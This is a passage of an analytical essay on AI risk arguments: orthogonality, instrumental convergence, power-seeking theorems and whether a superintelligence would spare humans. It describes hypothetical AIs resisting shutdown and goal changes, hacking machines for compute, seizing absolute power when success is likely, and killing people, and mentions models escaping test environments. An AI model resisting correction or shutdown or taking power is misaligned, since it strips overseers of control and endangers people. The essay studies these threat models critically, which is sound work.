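The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. If he has to choose between an agonising operation next Tuesday and a much milder one on Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. He knows that it will hurt more and that he is the person it will hurt. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

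Parfit used the case to argue against the view that being rational only means having consistent beliefs and acting on your desires. By that standard nothing is wrong with the man, but something obviously is, so some desires must be irrational in themselves.

Bentham's Bulldog (the pseudonym of the philosopher Matthew Adelstein) applies this to AI in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023). He argues that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and he would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Likewise, a mind millions of times smarter than John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the last century, would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. Being able to imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser doesn't show that a superintelligence would be one, since people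 can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, and nobody expects a superintelligence to reject evolution.

One commenter answered that Parfit built the case to rule this out. The man knows all the relevant facts, including that "Tuesday" is only a label, and he has thought it through, yet he still has a ridiculous desire. Anyone who says a cleverer man would lose the desire is assuming the point in dispute.

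The philosopher Richard Chappell, who also replied to the post, is a moral realist and thinks the case supports orthogonality. He separates following good procedures, such as weighing evidence and avoiding contradictions, from responding correctly to what matters. He roughly equates the first with intelligence and the second with wisdom, so the man might have any amount of intelligence and still lack wisdom. Chappell pictures all possible beliefs as a spider's web with many dense clusters, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning pulls a thinker towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks the true one, so a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it.

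The man has one fault that more intelligence might expose. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday he would pay to move it back, so he loses money and gains nothing. A clever man would want to stop this. But given what he wants on Monday, the obvious solution is to sign a contract that doesn't let him leave the clinic. And a paperclip maximiser doesn't have this problem, since it wants the same thing every day.

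Bentham's Bulldog replied to Chappell that reasoning lets people grasp new truths as well as tidy up the beliefs they start with. A superintelligence would have to know mathematics, even though numbers, like moral truths, can't be seen or touched. But mathematical errors lead to contradictions and eventually to practical failures, such as a rocket missing the moon. Giving morality no weight would not reduce a paperclip maximiser's output, except where it needed to understand people in order to deal with them. For that purpose it would study their ethics without accepting them, as an atheist historian studies theology.

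The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Bentham's Bulldog quotes, finds it odd that an AI would master all of human moral philosophy to deceive people better, yet never use it to question its own orders. He says, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." That seems fair. Armstrong's thought experiments don't show that brilliant minds would commonly keep foolish goals, though Parfit's case doesn't show that they would drop them.

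### Learning right and wrong along with everything else

In 2020 Peter Railton, a moral philosopher at the University of Michigan, suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, any highly intelligent AI might have a sensitivity to ethics that is "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities. As evidence he pointed to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton was describing what AIs would be like by default and did not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his suggestion could be right even if Bostrom's thesis is true.

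Dung gives the same answer to Railton as to Müller and Cannon. An AI may need moral skill to become generally intelligent, but having the skill is different from wanting to use it for good. A con artist, for example, has to be sensitive to other people's feelings to deceive them.

This answer is a little too quick, because Railton may mean that the caring comes with the skill. Dung in effect recognises this when he says that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that an AI can't learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. He thinks present methods suggest otherwise. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose what to reward, and within a few technical limits the same method will make a system good at whatever they choose, however silly. In a well-known example from 2016, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to steer in endless circles because that scored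 more points than finishing the race. Getting better at scoring points didn't lead it to adopt the goal of finishing the race.

But a boat in a video game needs very little understanding of the world. Dung acknowledges that nobody knows whether engineers could train all of a superintelligence's abilities with just any reward. If they couldn't, the abilities would limit the goals. He also doubts how far his argument extends beyond reinforcement learning. This matters for language models, which learn most of what they know before that stage, from text that mixes facts and values. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, but that goes too far, because how some AIs learn can't rule out other possible minds. The way language models learn is still a reason to think that the AIs people build may not be much like the paperclip maximiser, provided that they keep the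 values they learn.

The evidence from psychopaths is inconclusive. It suggests that the two kinds of learning are connected in humans, perhaps because both evolved from the same parts. But it also shows that the connection can break and leave a person who functions well enough to be dangerous.

### What if moral truth doesn't favour people?

Suppose there are moral truths, and a superintelligence finds them and acts on them. People will then be safe only if preserving them is morally required. Müller and Cannon mention in passing that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse them. Bentham's Bulldog readily accepts that if killing everyone really were right, the AI should do it and people shouldn't try to avoid it.

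In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that this is a present danger because some people in AI companies believe in total utilitarianism. This is the view that the right action is whichever produces the largest sum of pleasure minus suffering, counting every being that can feel. The theory gives no special weight to being human. If AIs could feel, and could get far more pleasure than people from the same amount of electricity, the sum would be largest in a world that gave them everything.

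Hendrycks cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. He calls the human share a terrarium, but it would be large. If the resources were those of our galaxy, which has at least a hundred billion stars, humans would have at least ten million stars. Hendrycks is more worried about what utilitarians would do if they had to choose between the AIs and humans, and thinks they would almost certainly choose the AIs.

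He also reports estimates by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals would be comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally better and the universe would be a better place. Critch thinks another 5% or so would accept it because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are his impressions, not survey results. Hendrycks allows that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he fears they would accept a higher risk of it than the public would, for example by releasing AIs with utilitarian values after voters had decided to keep humans in charge. Adelstein has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", on the grounds that they are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right.

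Whether or not Hendrycks is right about the companies, the essay makes moral truth less reassuring. He rejects utilitarianism largely because it could recommend replacing people. But the harm a moral theory would do to those who now hold power is weak evidence against it, since slave owners could have made the same objection to equality. Many other theories forbid killing people to increase total happiness, and one of those may be correct. Nobody knows which theory is correct, and the hope was that a superintelligence would find out.

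Even a true morality that protected humans might not suit the people who built the AI. Sekatskaya points out that an AI that discovered its instructions were wrong would have a duty to disobey them. Such an AI would fail any test of obedience, even if it were an excellent ruler.

### Why possible is not the same as likely

None of this gives the probability that an AI would be unkind to humans. Arbital's entry observes that if minds could be described in a million bits, there would be 2 to the power of a million of them, so it would be surprising if none had any particular strange goal. That is a reason to think such minds are possible. It doesn't show that an AI will almost certainly be unkind, as some people infer from the idea that hardly any of those minds are kind to humans, because engineers don't choose minds at random. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish,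 but nearly all the books in a library make sense because somebody wrote them on purpose.

Caplan objected in 2016 that Yudkowsky's argument left out how likely AIs are to be dangerous. He agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but thought this a "flimsy reason to worry", asking what creature or group is, since humanity certainly isn't. He wrote that Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow only if the first premise were that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice".

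Caplan found that premise plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and these seemed to him no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. He was even a little less worried about AIs playing a larger part in nuclear politics, given how much human error and passion it has involved. He was right about the logic, but his reason for staying calm is much weaker because it leaves out accidents. The boat went round in circles although nobody at OpenAI wanted it to, and a commenter under Caplan's post pointed out that every large computer program has had bugs.

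How worried people are about AI doesn't depend much on whether they accept the orthogonality thesis. Caplan granted that AIs won't automatically be nice but saw little to fear. Bentham's Bulldog gave the thesis only about even odds, but still put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 8%.

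## Whether almost any goal gives an AI reason to seize power

An AI with a harmless goal could still have reason to seize power, because many different goals are easier to achieve with the same resources and protections. This is called instrumental convergence. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It could count more accurately with better instruments, more computers and nobody able to switch it off, and much the same things would help a paperclip maximiser. If the sand counter were capable enough to get them by force, it could endanger people even though its goal is harmless.

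### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that AIs with harmless goals could still do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it will try to get more, if necessary by breaking into other machines. It will resist anyone who tries to give it a different goal, and it will want to improve its own algorithms because better ones would help in every future game. Omohundro thought that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In a later version of the argument, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot robs banks because it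 could use the money for chess books and tutors.

Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His claim allows for a chess robot that lets people unplug it, but he doubted that simple precautions would work. If designers lock the robot out of its own code, it will treat the lock as a problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing its code, it might build a second machine to run the improved version.

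In 2012 Bostrom listed five things that he thought would help an agent reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations": survival, keeping its present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He didn't like calling them "drives", because people can find something useful, such as filling in a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

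He also gave exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with its goals carries on. An agent with a reliable expert to consult may not need to become cleverer. Thinking also uses resources. A young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a rock to settle on for life, then digests part of its brain.

Even an AI with a modest goal could have reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom considers one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. It could use more resources to check, and then to verify that check. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop.

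### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people use "instrumental convergence" for three claims, each much stronger than the one before:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

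When Bostrom states the thesis, he goes in a single sentence from claiming that power is useful to claiming that agents will pursue it. Arguments for catastrophe, such as a well-known one by Carlsmith, depend on the claim that AI would disempower humans.

Thorstad illustrates the gaps with his own attitude to money. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most of them don't find the prospect appealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

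The example shows that wanting power doesn't make an agent ruthless. But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples, and Omohundro's robot has none. The argument then depends on what an AI would care about besides its main goal, and how much.

A small mistake in an AI's values, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea (Thorstad's example), wouldn't be enough to make it dangerous in this way. For catastrophe, the AI has to give far too little weight to human disempowerment or have another goal that can outweigh it. The second can happen even when the AI gives disempowerment a large negative value. An AI that counts the loss of human control as minus a million and each paperclip as plus one will still take over if that gets it more than a million extra paperclips.

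Thorstad doubts that developers would produce an AI like this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when asked to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would do that. It answered no, because its aim would be to save lives and not to create unnecessary harm. Thorstad concludes that AIs that understand language don't need people to spell out their goals in a crude formula, and so are less likely to take a badly worded goal literally.

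That is a fair reply to Russell's story but a weak test, because the answer shows only that GPT-4o can identify what people consider wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and, as Thorstad said, was far from the best model available, but the newer models that long ago overtook it would presumably just explain the objection better. A superintelligence that meant to infect everybody would also say no if someone asked. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026 could probably have explained why they shouldn't.

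### A theorem about keeping options open

Arguments like Omohundro's are informal, and sceptics suspected that the people making them were merely projecting human ambition onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues therefore looked for a claim they could prove.

The model has a finite number of world states. In each state, the agent picks an action that takes it to another state. Each state gives the agent a reward, and the list of rewards, *R*, represents its goal. The agent chooses the plan with the largest total reward, after multiplying each reward that is *t* steps away by *γ* to the power *t*. The number *γ* is between 0 and 1 and measures patience. An agent with *γ* close to 1 weights distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

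Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power an agent has in state *s* is:

Power(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent can get from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't change that. E is the average over all the goals the agent might have. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which stops the number from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

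Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle permanently in one of three other states. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. We don't know its goal, so we draw a reward for each of the four end states independently and at random from between 0 and 1. Shutting down gives the agent 1/2 on average, while carrying on lets it choose the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4. (The best of *k* such draws averages *k*/(*k* + 1).) So the agent has more power if it carries on.

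Shutdown is best only when its reward is the highest of the four. All the rewards come from the same distribution, so each state is equally likely to have the highest, and shutdown is best for one agent in four. With *n* other end states, it is best for one agent in *n* + 1, so with 99 others, only one random agent in a hundred lets people switch it off.

The theorem itself doesn't need independent draws. It applies to any goal, in the sense that it compares the goal with its reshuffled versions. Suppose the four end states are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to some agent. There are 24 ways of dealing those four numbers out to the four states, and shutdown gets the 3 in six of them. If each way of dealing has one vote, carrying on wins by 18 to 6. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that something holds for "most" reward functions. Option *a* beats option *b* for most of them if,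 whatever *R* one starts from,

#{*R*′ : *a* is better than *b*} ≥ #{*R*′ : *b* is better than *a*}

where # counts the members of a set and *R*′ runs through all the reshufflings of *R*. The sign is "at least as many", so by itself "most" allows a tie.

The proof swaps rewards between states. If a dealing makes shutdown the best state, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a given other state makes that state the best instead. This swap never turns two different dealings into the same one, so at least as many dealings favour the other state as favour shutdown.

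In general, let *F*(*s*) be the set of futures open to the agent from state *s*. (Strictly, it records how often the agent would visit each state under each possible plan, with later visits counting for less.) Let *φ* be a relabelling that swaps some of the states in pairs. Then:

If *φ*(*F*(*s*′)) ⊆ *F*(*s*), then Power(*s*, *γ*) ≥ Power(*s*′, *γ*) for most reward functions.

If everything the agent could do from state *s*′ has a counterpart among the things it could do from state *s*, then *s* usually gives it at least as much power as *s*′. An agent that is shut down stays in a single state, so almost any situation with a few alternatives gives it more power. In the video game Pac-Man, a patient agent will usually avoid letting a ghost catch it immediately, even though most possible goals have nothing to do with the game's score.

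An action that gives an agent more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues construct a case that amounts to choosing between a long road to three towns and a short cut to only two of them. The long road keeps more options open, but two thirds of agents prefer a town the short cut reaches, so they take it.

The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to many agents that choose less well. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that a superintelligence would seek power. Extrapolating from the theorem, they conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. The conjecture is the worrying claim, since an agent could avoid shutdown without taking anything from anyone.

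### Counting sheep in Dreamland

Thorstad objects that a result about avoiding shutdown helps answer the suggestion that somebody could just switch off an AI that tried to take over, but doesn't show that the AI would want to take over in the first place. "Power" in the theorem only means being well placed to reach one's goals, whatever they are. For example, an AI that wants to save the whales gains power in this sense when it learns where they are.

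He also thinks that if the theorem did describe a real danger, engineers could easily remove it. They could replace the shutdown state with a region called Dreamland, containing many states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland.

Suppose ten such states replace shutdown in the small case. There are now 13 end states, ten of them in Dreamland, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. So 10 agents in 13, or about 77%, will choose to stay in Dreamland forever. By the same counting, three quarters of agents refused to shut down in the original case. Going to Dreamland even increases the agent's power, since the best of ten randomly drawn rewards averages 10/11, compared with 3/4 for the best of three.

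Someone who trusts the counting has to accept that the problem has an easy solution. They could reply that the trick wouldn't work on a sophisticated agent, which would see little difference between ten ways of counting sheep and give them all roughly the same reward. If the rewards are exactly the same, Dreamland counts as one state again and only one agent in four goes there. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this reply. But it implies that the number of states on the diagram was never a reliable guide to where agents go, because the result depends on which differences the agent cares about.

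This is a serious problem for the theorem as a forecast. It is less of a problem for Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on counting states. A chess robot can't play chess in Dreamland, so it won't go there, no matter how many possible states Dreamland has. Omohundro's argument covers only agents that want something in the outside world and need time and equipment to get it. The theorem can't show how many of the AIs that companies build will be like that.

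### Why reshuffled goals may never occur

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the reshuffling. Suppose he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. These four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and helping gets the highest number in only six. So "most" versions of his values favour a crime.

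Nobody would conclude that he is lucky not to be a criminal, or that three quarters of people with a similar upbringing would attack the old lady. Thinking of more crimes he could commit would raise the fraction without making him more dangerous. He came to value helping her because of what helping and murder are like, and a slightly different childhood wouldn't have led him to value murder instead.

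The same applies to training. Developers reward some kinds of behaviour and not others, and a language model's training text includes many explanations of why murder is bad. The model's goals may well differ from the ones its developers wanted, but probably not the way a reshuffled list differs from the original. An assistant trained to be helpful might end up wanting people's approval more than their good, but it is much less likely to end up wanting their disapproval. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this, acknowledging that some reshufflings might be more likely than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

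They added that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's objection doesn't remove that worry, because the goals that training is likely to produce could be dangerous too. For example, an AI that wanted approval above all might get the most of it by controlling the people who give it.

### A bias but not a guarantee

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that nobody has any idea what a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, would want. He assigns a random number to every way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia wants it. The numbers are independent, and no outcome is favored in advance.

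If Sia makes only one decision, between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to turn humanity into raw materials. For example, she might want to calculate the digits of pi and prefer not to interrupt this to use humanity for raw materials.

With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each lead to a different certain outcome, and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values she places on the four outcomes follow a normal distribution, she picks the coin toss about 30% of the time and each of the certain acts about 35%. The value of the coin toss is an average of two numbers, and averages are less often extreme, so it is less often the best of the three. This bias doesn't clearly make Sia want to survive because, as Gallow points out, keeping a new and disruptive agent alive may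 leave more to chance than ending its life.

Gallow finds two further biases when one decision leads to another. Sia tends to protect her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and she tends to choose acts that give her more choices later, which resembles what Turner and colleagues found. But Gallow counts something as a bias if Sia chooses it more often than she would by picking blindly, so with three options, choosing it 35% of the time is enough. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He says the biases "at best weakly support" the conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

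Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help him, but he doesn't plan to spend his life pursuing it. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

The paper's argument is weakest on how the biases add up over a long life with many decisions, which is probably the most important case for a superintelligence. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader argued that nearly all random desires would favour gaining control early and using it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what would happen in that case.

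### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the sceptics that the existing theorems are too narrow, but thinks the basic idea is partly right. He also considers agents with random goals. In his model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or give those outcomes a wider range of probabilities.

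If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the extra abilities would help the agent get more of whatever it wants, practically every agent with any preferences will choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival and money come close to providing such abilities. But real choices usually add some abilities and remove others, and then it may be impossible to say which option gives more power.

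Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every case. Suppose the future could go in four ways. One machine lets an agent rule out any one of them and makes the other three equally likely. A second machine lets it raise the chance of any one to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that finds three futures perfect and one worthless is certain to get a perfect future with the first machine and has a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that finds one future perfect and three worthless has a 1/3 chance of a perfect future with the first machine and a 1/2 chance with the second. The two agents therefore want different kinds of power, and someone who doesn't know which kind of agent an AI is can't predict which machine it will take.

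Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can have the one it most prefers, whatever that is. Nobody will ever have absolute power in the strict sense, but Tarsney shows that power which comes close is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful have rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they might want, such as a quiet life.

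This matters especially for a superintelligence, because it might have a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in capability large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Suppose an AI rates outcomes from 0 to 1. It expects *s* if it keeps working for people, 1 if it seizes absolute power, and 0 if it tries and fails. If it succeeds with probability *p*, trying is worth *p* on average, so it should try whenever *p* is greater than *s*. An AI that expects 0.6 from working for people will keep doing so if its chance of success is one in a thousand, but will rebel if the chance is 95%, even though its goals haven't changed. An AI that expects 0.99 will leave people in charge in both cases.

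Ordinary people don't rob banks because they think it's wrong and because they would probably get caught. Greater capability weakens only the second reason. Some people argue that taking over would also have smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a person, but Gallow replies that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the downsides are small without knowing what the AI wants. Gallow is right about that, but the chance of success does rise with capability, whatever the AI wants. To refrain from seizing power, a superintelligence without serious rivals would therefore need to have stronger scruples than a person does, or be much more content with the way things are.

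An AI with good values could still be tempted by power if those values concern only results. An AI that cared only about people flourishing, for example, would prefer to have absolute power. Tarsney notes that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza together and each would accept whatever toppings anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can usually gain power only if another loses it. A benevolent AI that disagreed with people about what was good for them would therefore have a reason to take control.

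An aversion to taking power could hold an AI back, as could a wish to leave people in charge even when they are mistaken. Tarsney accepts that nobody could say for certain that an AI with such an aversion would choose more power. He adds that if nothing is known about an AI's goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. Developers aren't in that position, since they can try to train the aversion in, and a corrigible AI would have something like it. Tarsney takes no view on how hard that training would be. But he thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power is "more than enough to worry about", and the sceptics' arguments don't show that the chance is lower.

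Rivals could also hold a superintelligence back. Bostrom made this qualification in 2012, writing that an agent competing with others of similar ability might not find it worthwhile to keep gathering resources, and that nobody fully understood how several superintelligences would deal with one another. If many AIs of similar ability exist, none of them may have much chance of absolute power, and instrumental convergence is then little help in predicting what they will do. If one gets far ahead, even a fairly ordinary goal could make it dangerous.

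## Whether an indifferent superintelligence would have reasons to spare humans

An AI that could take everything people have, and gave no weight to their welfare, might still be better off leaving them alone. It might keep people alive because they make things it wants, because fighting them would take a lot of effort, or because space holds far more resources than Earth. Some people add that hardly any mind would be perfectly indifferent, and that even slight kindness would be enough for an AI to spare humans if doing so took almost no resources.

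### Trading with something that is better at everything

An AI that does everything better than people could still have reason to buy things from them, as economists have known since David Ricardo's work in the early nineteenth century. Suppose an AI can make 100 units of good A or 100 units of good B in a day, while a human can make 1 A or 4 B. The AI gives up one A for every B it makes. The human gives up only a quarter of an A, so she has what economists call a comparative advantage in B. If they trade at half an A per B, she can spend the day making 4 B and exchange them for 2 A, twice what she could have made herself. The AI gives 2 A for goods that it would have given up 4 A to make, so it gains 2 A.

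But the human has to eat and live somewhere. Suppose the land and energy that keep her alive would yield the AI 50 A a day if it used them for its own machines. By taking them, the AI gains 50 A and loses the 2 A it made from trade, so it is better off unless taking them uses up more than 48 A a day. Ricardo compared trading with not trading. He assumed that both sides go on existing and keep what they own, so his argument can't show that they will. Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, using the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories once their work was worth less than their hay.

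If the AI respected property, someone with land to spare could rent it out for nearly 50 A a day and never work again, while someone who owned nothing would earn 2 A a day and couldn't pay the rent. So people's safety would depend much more on whether the AI let them keep their land than on what they could make.

A strong species sometimes has a selfish reason to protect a weak one. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of bees, which people could wipe out but look after because they pollinate crops. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that humans would be useful in this way for long. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), he says people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something they would find more useful. A superintelligence could presumably turn a human's atoms into a better trading partner.

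### Would a greedy AI tax people instead of robbing them?

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that greed itself could restrain an AI, even one that people could neither punish nor escape. A dictator who expects to rule for decades leaves farmers enough grain to plant next year. Thompson thinks a superintelligence might treat humanity the same way. Let *S* be what the AI gets in a year by taking everything, *T* what it gets each year by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each later year if it has robbed people and they no longer bother to produce much. Let *δ* be its patience, from 0 to 1. It prefers taxing if:

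*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

With *S* = 100, *T* = 40 and *s* = 10, the AI taxes people rather than robbing them if its discount factor *δ* is at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software doesn't grow old. He warns that designers who try to make AIs safe by making them short-sighted may make the powerful ones more inclined to steal. He thinks even an AI with only one chance to rob people might pay them if they refused to produce more than they needed until it paid in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has produced yet.

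The argument works for a king who needs his peasants. It assumes that *s* is smaller than *T*, meaning that robbery reduces the robber's later income. But an AI that replaced people with its own machines might get more from the land afterwards. If *s* is 50 instead of 10, the left side of the formula can't exceed 50 while the right side is still 60, so the AI won't settle for taxes however patient it is. Patience then makes things worse for people, because a patient AI cares more about the larger future income. A strike wouldn't help either if the AI wanted the land the strikers occupy.

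If there were several AIs of similar strength, people could leave one for another. Thompson describes a "market for theft", in which people leave an AI that takes too much for one that takes less, and each AI limits what it takes to avoid losing them. This works only if at least one AI wants what people produce. The AIs would also compete for land and energy, which would raise the price of both for anyone who had to buy them.

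### Legal rights as a peace offer

Robbery also becomes less attractive if the AI has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and its victim 0. If the other side is peaceful, attacking yields 5 instead of 3. If the other side attacks, attacking back yields 1 instead of 0. So both attack, and each gets 1.

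Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits, as companies already do. An AI that can keep what it earns has a reason to want the arrangement to continue. If trade raises the reward for peace from 3 to 6, an AI that expects people to keep the peace does best by keeping it too. An AI that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so each side also needs some reason to trust the other. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they say they don't rely on rights that only protect an AI's wellbeing because people couldn't credibly promise to honour such rights as AIs became more capable, and in many cases even a credible promise wouldn't prevent a conflict.

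Offering these rights makes sense for an AI about as capable as a person, which would find a stolen fortune hard to keep and could do well as an honest business, but it would do little to protect humans from a superintelligence that no court can punish. If such an AI could gain 50 by seizing everything, with no risk, a right worth 6 would not stop it. Rights might even help AIs reach that position sooner by letting them build up wealth legally. The proposal would be most useful before any AI was that strong, when it could remove a reason for AIs to rebel early and for people to strike first.

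### What a war would cost

Yudkowsky's essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. A commenter there pointed out that some countries have almost no army and yet nobody invades them. The usual explanation in social science is that war tends to leave even the stronger side worse off than a bargain would. This would protect people from a superintelligence only if they could seriously harm it, and the further ahead it got, the less damage they could do.

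If people are too weak to deter an AI, killing them may not be worth the effort. Soares thinks they would still pose one danger, because they could build another superintelligence, and he expects that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments on Soares's post. He thought several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with keeping the human fed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who also commented, thought killing most people would be a more plausible strategy for a weak AI than for a very powerful one. The most dangerous time may therefore be when an AI is strong enough to take power but not strong enough to be sure of keeping it.

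If there were many AIs, they might also leave humans' property alone to avoid setting a precedent that could be used against them. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, the economist James Miller (2023) reports this argument from Robin Hanson, also an economist, who notes that people don't murder rich pensioners for their money. Morality is part of the reason, but everyone who benefits from markets also has an interest in secure property. If the AIs robbed humanity because it was weak, each would have to wonder whether it might one day be the weakest and lose its property too. The AIs would give up little by letting humans keep theirs.

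Yudkowsky expects instead that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They could read one another's code and so make binding agreements, which humans could neither check nor join. Miller accepts that this could happen, and concludes that people might be safer if AIs couldn't understand one another. Hanson's argument is stronger if the AIs differ a lot in ability or expect much better ones to replace them. Twenty equally capable AIs with a reliable treaty could exclude humans from it with little fear that the precedent would be used against them.

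### Ants and sunlight

A commenter on Caplan's post quoted Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that very clever AIs will mostly be interested in one another, as goats are mostly interested in other goats. Schmidhuber also compared humans to ants, arguing that people are much cleverer than ants but don't exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes". The commenter thought that an indifferent AI might ignore people and move into space, which suits machines better.

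Another commenter objected that ants do useful ecological work and, unlike humans, couldn't threaten the stronger party. A simpler problem is that builders don't move an anthill before they pour concrete. Ants have survived people's indifference because people have left them plenty of places to live, but an AI might not leave humans any.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth's plants alive, it would have to leave a gap. Earth is a disc of radius *r* as seen from the Sun, at a distance *d*, so its share of the sunlight is:

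π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*²

With *r* at 6,400 kilometres and *d* at 150 million, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault can easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Similarly, an AI that didn't care about anyone on Earth would have no reason to leave the gap, however little it would lose by doing so.

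Soares points out that the AI can use both Earth and the rest of space, so what matters is whether the energy here is worth more than the effort of collecting it. The AI also has a strong reason to use the Sun, which *On Eating the Sun* notes holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Extra energy early on could let the AI's probes set off sooner and reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of range.

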